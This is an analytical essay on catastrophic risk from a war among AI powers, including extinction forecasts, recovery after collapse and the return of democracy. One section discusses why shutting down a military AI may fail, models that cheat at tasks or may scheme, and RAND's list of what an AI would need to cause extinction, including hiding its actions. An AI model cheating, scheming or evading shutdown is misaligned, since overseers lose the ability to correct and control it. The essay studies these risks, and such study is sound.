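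Scientists have mostly responded to the risk of mirror life with voluntary restraint. Funders in the European Union, the United States and China supported mirror-life projects as recently as 2019, but Think Global Health reports no remaining research that aims to create mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and commitments by scientists and funders, followed by regulation of the key technologies. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. An October 2026 paper, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, proposes a way to detect mirror life with light. Voluntary restraint works while laboratories are few and scientists talk to each other, and a disorderly conflict would threaten both conditions.

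If the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria is right, a government at war would have little reason to use them as a weapon, because they would eventually kill its own people too. An accidental release, or a deliberate one by a group that wants everyone dead, is more likely.

### An AI that stays hostile

An AI could end up controlling an army without any plan to seize power. In a fast war, commanders might let it choose targets, run supply lines and direct repairs because people were too slow. Neither side could then safely take those powers back while the enemy's system was still running.

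Sienicki and Sienicki explain why an off switch might not be enough. To stop a dangerous process, people must notice it, find all the systems involved, have the authority to stop them, and keep essential services going in the meantime. Switching off one model does little if other copies keep running or people have already acted on its instructions. War makes each task harder. For example, officers with the authority to stop a system may be dead, and an AI that directs drones may also run the power supply, so shutting it down could cut off electricity.

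Barak doubts that current models would secretly exploit such a position. He describes their failures as "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task or break an obvious rule to finish it, but it does not usually pretend to work on the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. If that remains true, developers can use one model to watch another without the two colluding. But he cannot rule out that more capable models will scheme. Even bounded misalignment could be deadly in a weapon. A system ordered to destroy the enemy's ability to fight might interpret the order too literally and target every surviving farm and workshop.

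RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is the most direct attempt to find out whether a hostile AI could kill everyone. It tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to, and it excluded any collapse short of extinction, however severe.

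| Pathway | What the RAND team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction | More than 12,000 warheads could not hit everyone, or irradiate all farmland, and their fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs |
| Pathogens | Could not rule extinction out | The AI would have to find and kill isolated communities |
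| Deliberate heating of the planet | Extinction is possible, but AI's role is unclear | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases without anyone stopping them |

According to Scientific American, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that do the killing, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people.

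An AI war would encourage automation on a scale that meets some of these requirements in advance. Governments would connect AI to weapons and factories themselves, and military secrecy would hide much of what it did. The AI would need to persuade fewer people because soldiers and engineers would already be helping it to win. It would still need to have the goal, and to be able to run without people. The Sociable quotes the RAND team as judging that if enough people died, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that killed its maintenance workers too soon would therefore disable itself, which might spare survivors in remote places. They would lose this protection if robots could mine, build chips and repair power stations.

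*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to decide whether to kill the rest, and to do it. The reply also criticizes RAND for considering only three methods when a superintelligent AI might find others.

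The point about control is sound and especially relevant after a war, when the survivors are few and poorly armed. The Rotterdam comparison is less useful as a guide to extinction, because the occupiers wanted Dutch labour and goods and did not want to kill everyone. One commenter also defends RAND's narrow question, arguing that a study of whether AI could kill everyone need not cover every way it might rule them.

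Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for claims that AI would cause extinction, requiring separate evidence for each step from the first failure to its spread to the failure of every means of survival. They give no probability. The last step currently has the weakest evidence. Researchers have shown that AI can help with dangerous tasks and behave in ways its developers did not intend, but nobody has shown an AI that could keep an industrial economy running and search the whole planet for survivors. Forecasts of rapid automation are a good reason not to assume that AI will never be able to do so.

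### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

Some surveys have asked the same people about mass death and extinction, which gives a rough idea of how often they expect one to lead to the other. In 2008 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent put the total chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent. For engineered pandemics, the median was 10 per cent for at least a billion deaths and 2 per cent for extinction, which implies that one such disaster in five would kill everyone. For nuclear war, the figures were 10 and 1 per cent, or one in ten. For superintelligent AI, both were 5 per cent, which implies that any AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone. These figures are guesses by people who chose to attend a conference on the subject.

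The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, was a more careful study. In it, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions) exchanged arguments for months. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The last column shows the median forecast for extinction divided by the median for catastrophe.

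| Cause, by 2100 | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
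| | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |

The experts and the superforecasters both thought that a nuclear catastrophe would rarely kill everyone and that an AI catastrophe would do so much more often. They disagreed most about engineered pathogens. The experts' median forecasts imply that one in three of these catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in eighty for the superforecasters.

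Dividing the median chance of extinction by the median chance of catastrophe gives only a rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction, because the two medians may come from different forecasters. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 2, 10 and 40 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 1, 0.5 and 2 per cent. The medians are 10 and 1, which suggests that one catastrophe in ten ends in extinction, but the forecasters' own figures imply 50, 5 and 5 per cent.

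Under these definitions, a slow decline in population over fifty years might count as extinction but never as a catastrophe. A disaster that killed 11 per cent of people counts the same as one that killed 99 per cent, although the second would leave far fewer survivors to face whatever came next.

The forecasts are also old. They date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and many participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk, though we cannot infer from AI's skill at mathematics how many people would survive an attack.

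In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Those outcomes include a future in which people survive but are disempowered, so the survey cannot show how many researchers expected everyone to die.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that better protection can make catastrophes look deadlier while making the world safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the chance of extinction is 2 per cent, so one catastrophe in ten kills everyone. Suppose better vaccines then prevent most of the milder pandemics, and the figures fall to 8 and 1.6 per cent. One catastrophe in five would now end in extinction, even though the total risk of extinction is lower.

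None of these surveys asked about a war among many AI powers. The nuclear figures, 2 and 7 per cent, are probably too low for such a war if it also releases engineered pathogens or leaves autonomous weapons running. The AI figures, 18 and 25 per cent, may be too high, because forecasters may have been thinking of a superintelligent AI that wanted everyone dead. A war between governments could end with no such AI in control.

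## Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society

People could survive a war among AI powers but never rebuild what it destroyed, and humanity would then lose most of the future it would have lost through extinction. The case for risking disorder therefore depends on survivors being able to rebuild industry and not soon losing it again.

Rodriguez thought it unlikely that everyone would die in the first decades after a collapse. She considered the longer term in a separate draft, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted in 2022 with a warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. The draft deals with a severe case in which the survivors' descendants have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. To regain today's technology, they would have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

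### Farming began many times and industry once

Farming seems easier to redevelop than industry. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people domesticated plants and animals independently in about a dozen regions after the last ice age ended and the climate steadied. Rodriguez infers that an unsuitable climate had been the main obstacle, and expects farming to return within years wherever the climate allows it. Her scenario, in which farming has been lost, is also harsher than most collapses would be, since many of today's subsistence farmers would probably keep farming throughout.

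The Industrial Revolution began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This may be because the conditions for it are extremely rare, or because steam engines and factories spread too quickly for anyone else to invent them independently. Rodriguez points to two societies that some historians think came close to industrializing. Rome had growing trade, rising coal production and property rights. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machines, and its farm output grew faster than its population. After 1127 the Song ruled only the south, and growth stalled when the dynasty fell in the thirteenth century.

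Economic historians disagree about why Rome and China did not have an industrial revolution. Some think a large market of people with money to spend was enough, in which case both had what they needed and were unlucky. Others think that industry also needed abundant natural resources, which empires could extract from their colonies. A third group adds a scientific culture, and wages high enough to make it worth replacing workers with machines that ran on cheap coal. If they are right, survivors might wait a very long time for the same combination.

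Rodriguez's best guess is that if history ran again, the conditions for industry would take 10,000 years to arise on average. Her pessimistic estimate is 90,000 years, which assumes Britain was so lucky that industry would have appeared that early in only one out of ten histories. Because the industrial revolution happened only once, we can't tell from it which estimate is closer.

### What the survivors would inherit

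A second attempt at industrializing would differ from the first because the survivors would live among the remains of an industrial society. Rodriguez estimates how much each resulting difference would speed up or slow the return of industry.

| What would be different | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
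| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, customs and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing her two waiting times by the last row gives 100 to 3,700 years for the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years for the pessimistic one.

Leftover goods could save survivors much work. Engineers took 200 to 300 years to perfect the first precise metal screw thread, but a survivor who found one in a ruined workshop could use it to cut more. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and scrap. In the 1980s a machinist made a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same. Rodriguez expects that with basic tools, manure and crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five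 other people, who could then do other work.

The multiplier for institutions and values is the largest and has the least evidence. Rodriguez calls it very speculative. She reasons that customs often outlast tools, as many religious norms and Roman political forms have. But those customs survived among people who still lived in towns and states, and it is hard to see how commercial law or scientific method would survive many generations of hunting and gathering. Without this multiplier, the combined multiplier is only about 0.5 to 9, and the longest recovery takes about 165,000 years.

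She doubts that survivors would refuse to rebuild because technology had caused the disaster. Every group would have to keep refusing for as long as people existed, even though any group that rebuilt would gain better tools and weapons.

### The odds against natural hazards

Rodriguez turns these times into odds by estimating the chance that an asteroid, supervolcano or other natural disaster would kill everyone before industry returned. The genus *Homo* has survived such hazards for so long that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. Using that rate, she puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

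The lower figure depends slightly on the method. If recovery takes exactly 33,000 years, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − 1/870,000)<sup>33,000</sup>, or about 96 per cent. Her 97 per cent matches a calculation in which recovery and extinction both happen at random times, after an average of 30,000 and 870,000 years respectively, so that recovery comes first in 870 cases out of 900.

The choice of method matters much more when the natural risk is higher. Rodriguez also tries a rate of 1 in 14,000, an upper limit based on the shorter history of *Homo sapiens*, and gets 32 per cent at the low end. A fixed wait of 33,000 years would give only 9 per cent. However, according to the study that supplied this limit, the true rate is likely to be below 1 in 87,000. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would give 68 per cent with the same fixed wait.

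A more serious limitation is that the calculation counts only natural hazards. Survivors of an AI war might also face leftover weapons or a pathogen that never died out. If these added a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving that risk for 1,000 years, but only a 4 per cent chance of surviving it for 33,000. The calculation also assumes that industry would eventually return. If there were a one-in-five chance that it never could, the 96 per cent would fall to 77.

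When Rodriguez posted the draft, she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote it, mainly because of global warming. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. A reader of the draft added other lasting obstacles, such as a disease that made dense settlement impossible, or the loss of the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize. The reader argued that without grasses, every early agricultural civilization except the one in the Andes would have been impossible.

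### Slower and faster estimates

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) divides the same process into three steps and estimates how long each took the first time.

| Step | Estimated time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | About 2,000 years | The beginnings of farming in the Near East |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | About 2,500 years | 23 regional histories from Seshat, a historical database |
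| Pre-industrial to industrial society | About 500 years | The falling share of people who work in farming since about 1500 |

The three steps would take about 5,000 years in total, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn's estimates assume good conditions and give little indication of whether each step would happen at all. Humans existed for around 200,000 years before anyone built a civilization, so he suspects that the step to farming could be unlikely, unless climate alone had prevented it earlier. He considers the middle step likely because China, Europe and the Americas each took it, but he is unsure about the last.

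For the first step, Jehn also uses *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, in which Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied population declines in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They inferred population changes from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. They counted a decline whenever the number of dates fell significantly below the expected trend, and found 154 declines.

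These declines lasted a median of 98 years. Only 31 per cent lasted 100 to 500 years, although Jehn writes that most took that long to recover from, and 19 per cent lasted more than 500. But 86 per cent of the declines ended with the population still below its starting level. They were counted as over because the population was no longer significantly below the trend.

Riris and colleagues also found that the more often a population had declined, the better it withstood later declines and the more fully it recovered from them. Jehn takes this as a warning, since modern civilization has had little practice at recovering. But the study is only a loose guide to a worldwide collapse, because it measures population rather than technology, and because people in a declining region could usually learn from neighbours or move away.

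Some readers of Rodriguez's draft expect a much faster recovery than either author does. One estimates 200 years, even if survivors had to start as hunter-gatherers. This reader expects them to take at most a century to reach the level of ancient Athens, and another to copy the machines they found, partly because their rulers would know that cannon and aircraft were possible and would pay to have them. Another suggests that developing countries that caught up with richer ones are a better comparison than the first Industrial Revolution.

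China industrialized quickly, cutting the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, but Jehn points out that it did so with technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialized. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have nobody to sell them machines or train their engineers. If one region kept its factories, the rest of the world could follow China's path, and recovery might take only decades.

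### Coal, oil and their substitutes

The first industrial societies burned coal from near the surface, and later ones drilled for oil that was easy to reach, but much of both is gone. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilization from scratch, told 80,000 Hours that people have used up the easily accessible oil but that a lot of coal remains near the surface in places such as China and Russia. Rodriguez's favourable view of the survivors' resources is not independent of his, because he supervised her research and she summarizes his book.

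As an example of coal still within reach, she cites the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double what all of Britain produced in 1850. It is a surface mine, so people could reach the coal without very advanced technology. A single year's output does not show how much coal is left, and today's miners use enormous machines to remove the rock above it. But survivors would need far less coal than we do. A deposit that could supply the mine for ten more years at the 2018 rate would last twenty at Britain's 1850 rate. Survivors would also need to live near the mine or have ships or railways to carry the coal.

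Charcoal, made by heating wood with little air, is the best-known substitute for coal. It burns hotter and produces less pollution. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, recounts Dartnell's example of Brazil, where blast furnaces use charcoal from eucalyptus trees. Iron-making can therefore continue without coal, at least where trees grow quickly.

Land limits how much charcoal a society can produce. By a common rule of thumb in economic history, an acre of managed woodland yields about as much energy in a year as a ton of coal. Replacing the coal that Britain produced in 1850 would have taken about 50 million acres of woodland, nearly the whole area of the island. The world has roughly ten billion acres of forest, so a small population could fuel an early industrial revolution with a tiny part of it. Those forests could not fuel today's economy, which burns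 more than eight billion tonnes of coal a year as well as oil and gas.

Wind and water could supply electricity, but early machines would produce little. A traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while Rodriguez estimates that supporting one average American takes about 90,000. Solar panels are very difficult to make from scratch, and steel, brick and cement all need intense heat. Dartnell concludes that rebuilding without fossil fuels is possible but extremely difficult, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his essay.

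Metals are less of a problem than fuel because people have already dug them up and refined them. Dartnell expects survivors to smelt the frames of ruined skyscrapers even after 1,000 years, when the corroded metal would still be a rich ore. Phosphorus, which crops need, is harder to recover because much of what farmers spread on fields washes into lakes and the sea. Rodriguez thinks phosphorus deposits would last for centuries, but a reader replies that people mine the easiest deposits first and that a poor society would pay much more for the rest.

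Another reader warns that expensive energy could prevent recovery, rather than just delay it, because the economy might grow no faster than the population. Every gain in output would then go on feeding more people, and nobody could save enough to build factories. Pre-industrial societies lived this way for most of history. William MacAskill, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, put the chance of recovery at 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources, and at less than 90 per cent if the easily accessible fossil fuels were gone. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that burning the remaining surface coal now would make a later collapse more dangerous.

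### Knowledge that lasts and knowledge that does not

A society that knows what to build can skip much of the work of invention. Dartnell's favourite example is germ theory. The Romans made glass and could have made lenses and a microscope, but they didn't know there was anything to look for. One sentence explaining that invisible organisms cause disease might have prevented centuries of suffering.

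Many books would survive. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 700,000 of them are in countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries.

But people have lost useful skills while examples were still in front of them. Until 1824, builders had mostly lost the ability to make concrete, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to make seaworthy canoes, so they could no longer leave. Small groups are especially likely to forget, because most pupils learn a skill slightly less well than their teacher, and a group with few pupils may have none who surpass the teacher. Rodriguez thinks books would make a crucial difference, but they would help only groups that could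 still read.

Dartnell is less satisfied with ordinary libraries, because their books often describe modern methods that require tools and materials survivors would not have. He told 80,000 Hours that survivors would need information arranged in steps, so that each technique supplied what the next one required. His own book does this in about 300 pages, which he calls a tiny sliver of what people would need. He would like a larger version kept in protected stores around the world, with conspicuous markers to help survivors find them. Surviving AI models might serve the same purpose for as long as their hardware lasted.

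Written instructions cannot replace practice. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) compares the problem to a bicycle, which a person may recognize without being able to ride. It also warns that survivors might not understand an archive, or even know it existed. A cheap test of written instructions would be to give a team of engineers a rebuilding manual and basic tools, and see how far they got in a year. Dartnell has proposed this as a television series, but nobody has made it.

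### How slow population growth would prolong the danger

A smaller population has fewer inventors and specialists, and a smaller market for factory goods. If one billion people survived and the population grew by 0.1 per cent a year, roughly the pace of the later Middle Ages, it would take about 2,080 years to reach eight billion. At 1 per cent a year, it would take about 210 years.

Survivors might not choose to have large families even if food were plentiful. Women in most rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, and some of the attitudes behind that choice could outlast the economy that produced them. One of Rodriguez's readers worries that low birth rates could prevent recovery or even lead to extinction. Another answers that birth rates would recover because people who wanted many children would make up a growing share of each generation. Such a recovery is plausible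 over several centuries, but it would not help in the first few decades.

The world had about a billion people when industry first spread, so the survivors would not need eight billion to start industrializing again. A low population would matter more later, when they tried to restore industries that depend on thousands of specialized suppliers. They could spend a long time with weapons that could destroy them but without the wealth to protect themselves. If the risk of another collapse were 5 per cent in each century of that period, it would be about 10 per cent over two centuries and about 64 per cent over twenty.

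### Why one recovery may not be enough

A society that rebuilt could collapse again, perhaps many times, as in Bostrom's "recurrent collapse". *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, an EA Forum post by Arepo, offers a way to calculate how repeated collapses would affect humanity's prospects. Arepo argues for measuring the chance of eventually reaching lasting safety, however many collapses happen on the way, rather than the chance of recovery. He takes lasting safety to mean settling other star systems.

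Arepo's models are Markov chains, which are lists of conditions, or states, with a fixed probability of moving from each one to each of the others. The next move depends only on the present state. The states include extinction, a struggle for survival, pre-industrial society, industrial society, and a "time of perils" in which people have weapons that could end their civilization but no self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth.

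The simplest of his three models, which he calls cyclical, gives every civilization the same chances at the same level of technology. A reduced version needs only four numbers. Let *s*, *x* and *c* be the chances that an advanced civilization reaches safety, dies out or collapses, so that they add up to 1. Let *r* be the chance that the survivors of a collapse rebuild an advanced civilization. If *P* is the chance of ever reaching safety, then

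*P* = *s* + *c* · *r* · *P*

because an advanced civilization either reaches safety directly or collapses, rebuilds and faces the same chances again. Solving for *P* gives

*P* = *s* / (1 − *c* · *r*)

Suppose *s* is 0.5, *x* is 0.2, *c* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.9. Then *P* is 0.5 / 0.73, or about 0.68. Survivors of a collapse must first rebuild, so their chance of reaching safety is 0.9 × *P*, or about 0.62. With these values, a collapse reduces humanity's chance of reaching safety by 10 per cent, while extinction reduces it to zero.

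That 10 per cent is the chance of failing to rebuild. If every attempt has the same prospects, the possibility of further collapses lowers humanity's chances both before and after the first collapse, so the first collapse still reduces those chances by the same proportion. People who expect survivors to recover can therefore accept the cyclical model without changing their minds. The objection is much stronger if later attempts have worse prospects than earlier ones.

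Arepo's second model, the decay model, allows for this by counting the collapses. Each civilization tends to use the resources that are easiest to reach. He expects that the first society to rebuild would probably still have some coal, but that later ones would have little fossil fuel worth extracting. He also expects phosphorus reserves to run out around the second or third rebuilding. Scrap metal would help, but some is lost each time it is recycled.

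The table shows one way this could work, using invented numbers. The chance of dying out stays at 0.2 in every attempt, but reaching safety and rebuilding both become harder, and there are at most five attempts.

| Attempt | Reaches safety | Collapses | Survivors rebuild | Chance of ever reaching safety, at the start of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
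| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.10 |

Just after the first collapse, the chance of ever reaching safety is 0.9 × 0.50, or 0.45, compared with 0.63 before it. The collapse reduces humanity's chance by about 29 per cent, nearly three times as much as in the cyclical model, although the survivors are just as likely to rebuild. After a second collapse, the chance is 0.25.

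Arepo guesses that a collapse would be almost as bad as extinction under some plausible assumptions, but he does not put numbers into the models in the post. Later civilizations could do better than earlier ones, for instance by treating dangerous technology more cautiously. A long gap between civilizations might also help, because after 10,000 years forests would have regrown and much of the extra carbon dioxide would have left the air, though the coal would not have been replaced.

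The two models imply different precautions. If resources run down quickly, humanity has a limited number of attempts, and leaving coal and phosphorus in the ground may help more than speeding up the next recovery. A nuclear war that burned cities would then be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people but left buildings and machines intact. If later attempts are hardly worse than the first but each is unlikely to succeed, small but lasting damage matters more. With *s* at 0.1, *x* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.8, lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts *P* from 0.36 to 0.28. The same change in the earlier example cuts it only from 0.68 to 0.66.

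His third model follows progress through the time of perils year by year, so it can include smaller setbacks. If the risk of a collapse is 0.2 per cent a year, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. Conflicts that stop well short of collapse can also add to this risk by keeping the world in danger for longer.

The models are an imperfect guide to the choice between disorder and dictatorship. Arepo acknowledges that they represent AI crudely and that a long-lasting totalitarian government could change the results. The models also count any outcome in which humanity reaches the stars as a success, even under a tyrant.

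### Simulations of collapse and recovery

Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, partly to find out how often a civilization would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect. In each future, society has a stock of resources that shrinks every year. Society collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a set period. When that period ends, a fixed fraction of the original stock returns and growth resumes.

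In the simulation, "Living with the Land", a low-impact society with scarce resources, starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it first collapses after 240 years. After a century of dormancy it gets back 60 units, which last only 24 years. It then alternates between 100 dormant years and 24 active ones, and is active for about 38 per cent of the millennium, the lowest share of the ten societies. If half the original stock returned after each collapse instead of a tenth, the share would rise to about 60 per cent.

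The researchers ran each future 200 times with slightly different numbers. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Two never collapsed, and one, a society that had merged with its technology, avoided collapse in about two thirds of its runs. A centralized authoritarian society short of resources averaged nearly ten collapses per run. This is only weak evidence against the assumption that central control brings stability, because the researchers chose the numbers for each kind of government to fit a story about it.

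The same caution applies to the other results. The two societies that never collapse use up no resources and face no disasters, so they cannot collapse. The fact that seven of the ten futures collapse does not mean that the chance of collapse is 70 per cent. Every collapse also ends in recovery after the set delay, which is like fixing *r* at 1 in Arepo's model. The same fraction of the stock returns each time, so the tenth recovery is no harder than the first.

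The simulations are more useful for comparing precautions. In most of the collapsing futures, the share of resources that returns after a collapse and the speed at which society uses them up made the most difference. The amount of technology that survived made almost no difference, but that is because the simulations count a society as active whenever it has resources, whatever it knows. The result is not a reason to neglect archives. The researchers recommend stores of knowledge and seeds, such as the vault in Svalbard, which holds more than a million seed samples.

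Random disasters mattered most in "Sword of Damocles", a future with advanced technology and a 0.5 per cent risk of disaster each year. Its resources would last about 1,600 years without a disaster, but it first collapsed after about 200 years on average. A world of rival AI powers probably resembles this future more than one that slowly exhausts its soil. Saving coal and books would help survivors rebuild, but if the yearly risk stayed at 0.5 per cent, they would still face about a 39 per cent chance of another collapse within a century.

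## Whether democracy and humane values would return

Survivors might rebuild everything that a war destroyed and still lose much of humanity's future, because the rebuilt society could be crueller or less free than today's. Beckstead (2015) made this case in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He disputed the view that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction with its long-term prospects relatively unchanged. He agreed that recovery was significantly more likely than not. But catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people are much more likely than extinction, so together they could pose a comparable risk to humanity's future, even if each did far less damage.

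The experts' forecasts in the 2023 tournament give a rough idea of how much of the future's value a survivable catastrophe would have to destroy to matter as much as extinction. They imply that a nuclear catastrophe with survivors is about 14 times as likely as one without, so it would have to destroy about 7 per cent. For AI catastrophes the ratio is only three to one, so the share would have to be about a third. Beckstead treated advanced AI as a possible exception to his argument.

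### Why survivors might have worse values

Beckstead starts by observing that the last few centuries have been unusual, bringing the spread of democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, women's equality and, by his account, the lowest rates of violence in history. Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened, and he guesses that they agree even less about what caused this social progress. He compares humanity to someone looking after a sapling without knowing how saplings work. That person could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood after losing 40 per cent of its branches.

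Past disasters are a poor guide to whether democracy and humane values would return. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed less than about 5 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent, but it came before most of the progress that a modern catastrophe could interrupt. Beckstead suggests several ways such an interruption could do lasting harm. A culture hostile to openness and equality might take root, and spread more easily than in the past because culture is becoming global. An authoritarian state might gain the kind of influence the United States has had. Wars between states might become common again while weapons kept improving.

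In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies. He doubts that survivors would replace them all, because he thinks today's level of democracy is "higher than we should expect given a reroll of history". He also expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. He offers no evidence for this second prediction in the passage, though hunger and fear would plausibly have such effects.

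Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, had made a similar argument in Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). Tomasik argues that contemporary society, despite its many faults, is remarkably humane by historical standards. A catastrophe that set civilization far back would be a "roll of the dice" on the conditions under which society redevelops. The result could be better than today's world, but we should expect it to be worse because today's world is unusually good. He adds that technology seems more inevitable than democracy, because military competition forces societies to improve their weapons but not to hold elections.

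Tomasik acknowledges that peace and cooperation may be necessary for advanced technology, in which case any society that regained the technology would have regained them too. He also accepts that a shared disaster can bring enemies together, as when governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War. But on balance he thinks wars usually cause more wars, and he doubts that the Second World War would have happened without the First.

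### Where democracies might survive

The most detailed reply is OscarD's *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026), written in September 2025 and posted the following March. It considers a war that starts when the country behind in the race for superintelligence becomes afraid, and that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. OscarD argues that Beckstead and MacAskill are too confident that the survivors would do worse than we have, but does not claim that the survivors would do better.

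OscarD takes both of them to expect that war would hit democracies hardest, and thinks this is probably wrong. North America and Europe would suffer terribly, but so would Russia, China, the Middle East and much of Africa. The places likely to suffer least are Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic. They are far from the likely targets and have coasts, fisheries or plenty of farmland for their populations.

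OscarD drew up that list partly by asking AI language models, but Boyd and Wilson's comparison of island refuges supports some of it. It is harder to say how much influence these countries would have afterwards. Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay have about 100 million people between them. If a billion people survived worldwide, these countries would have little more than a tenth of them, even if everyone there lived. They might have more influence than their share of the population if their ports, universities and power stations still worked. They would also have to ration food and fuel for years and decide what to do about boatloads of starving refugees, and a democracy might not survive such an emergency.

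### How often democracy has arisen

If the existing democracies fell, survivors would have to remember democracy or invent it again. To judge how likely invention is, OscarD had Anthropic's model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score each for how democratic it was and how closely its institutions descended from an earlier democracy. OscarD quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. About four looked like independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America, and Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico. OscarD concluded that democracy arises rarely, but often enough that at least one of a few dozen independent societies would probably develop some democratic elements.

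A simple calculation gives the same impression, but it divides by the wrong number. If each of 36 societies independently had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (70/74)<sup>36</sup>, or about 86 per cent. However, some of the 74 civilizations inherited democratic ideas and so never had the chance to invent them, and a civilization that lasted 2,000 years had far more chances than one that lasted 200.

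OscarD calls the count weak evidence for other reasons. It is often unclear how democratic an ancient society was, or whether it had borrowed democracy from a neighbour. Industrialization might also have produced democracy without any ancient example to copy, in which case the number of ancient origins would matter little.

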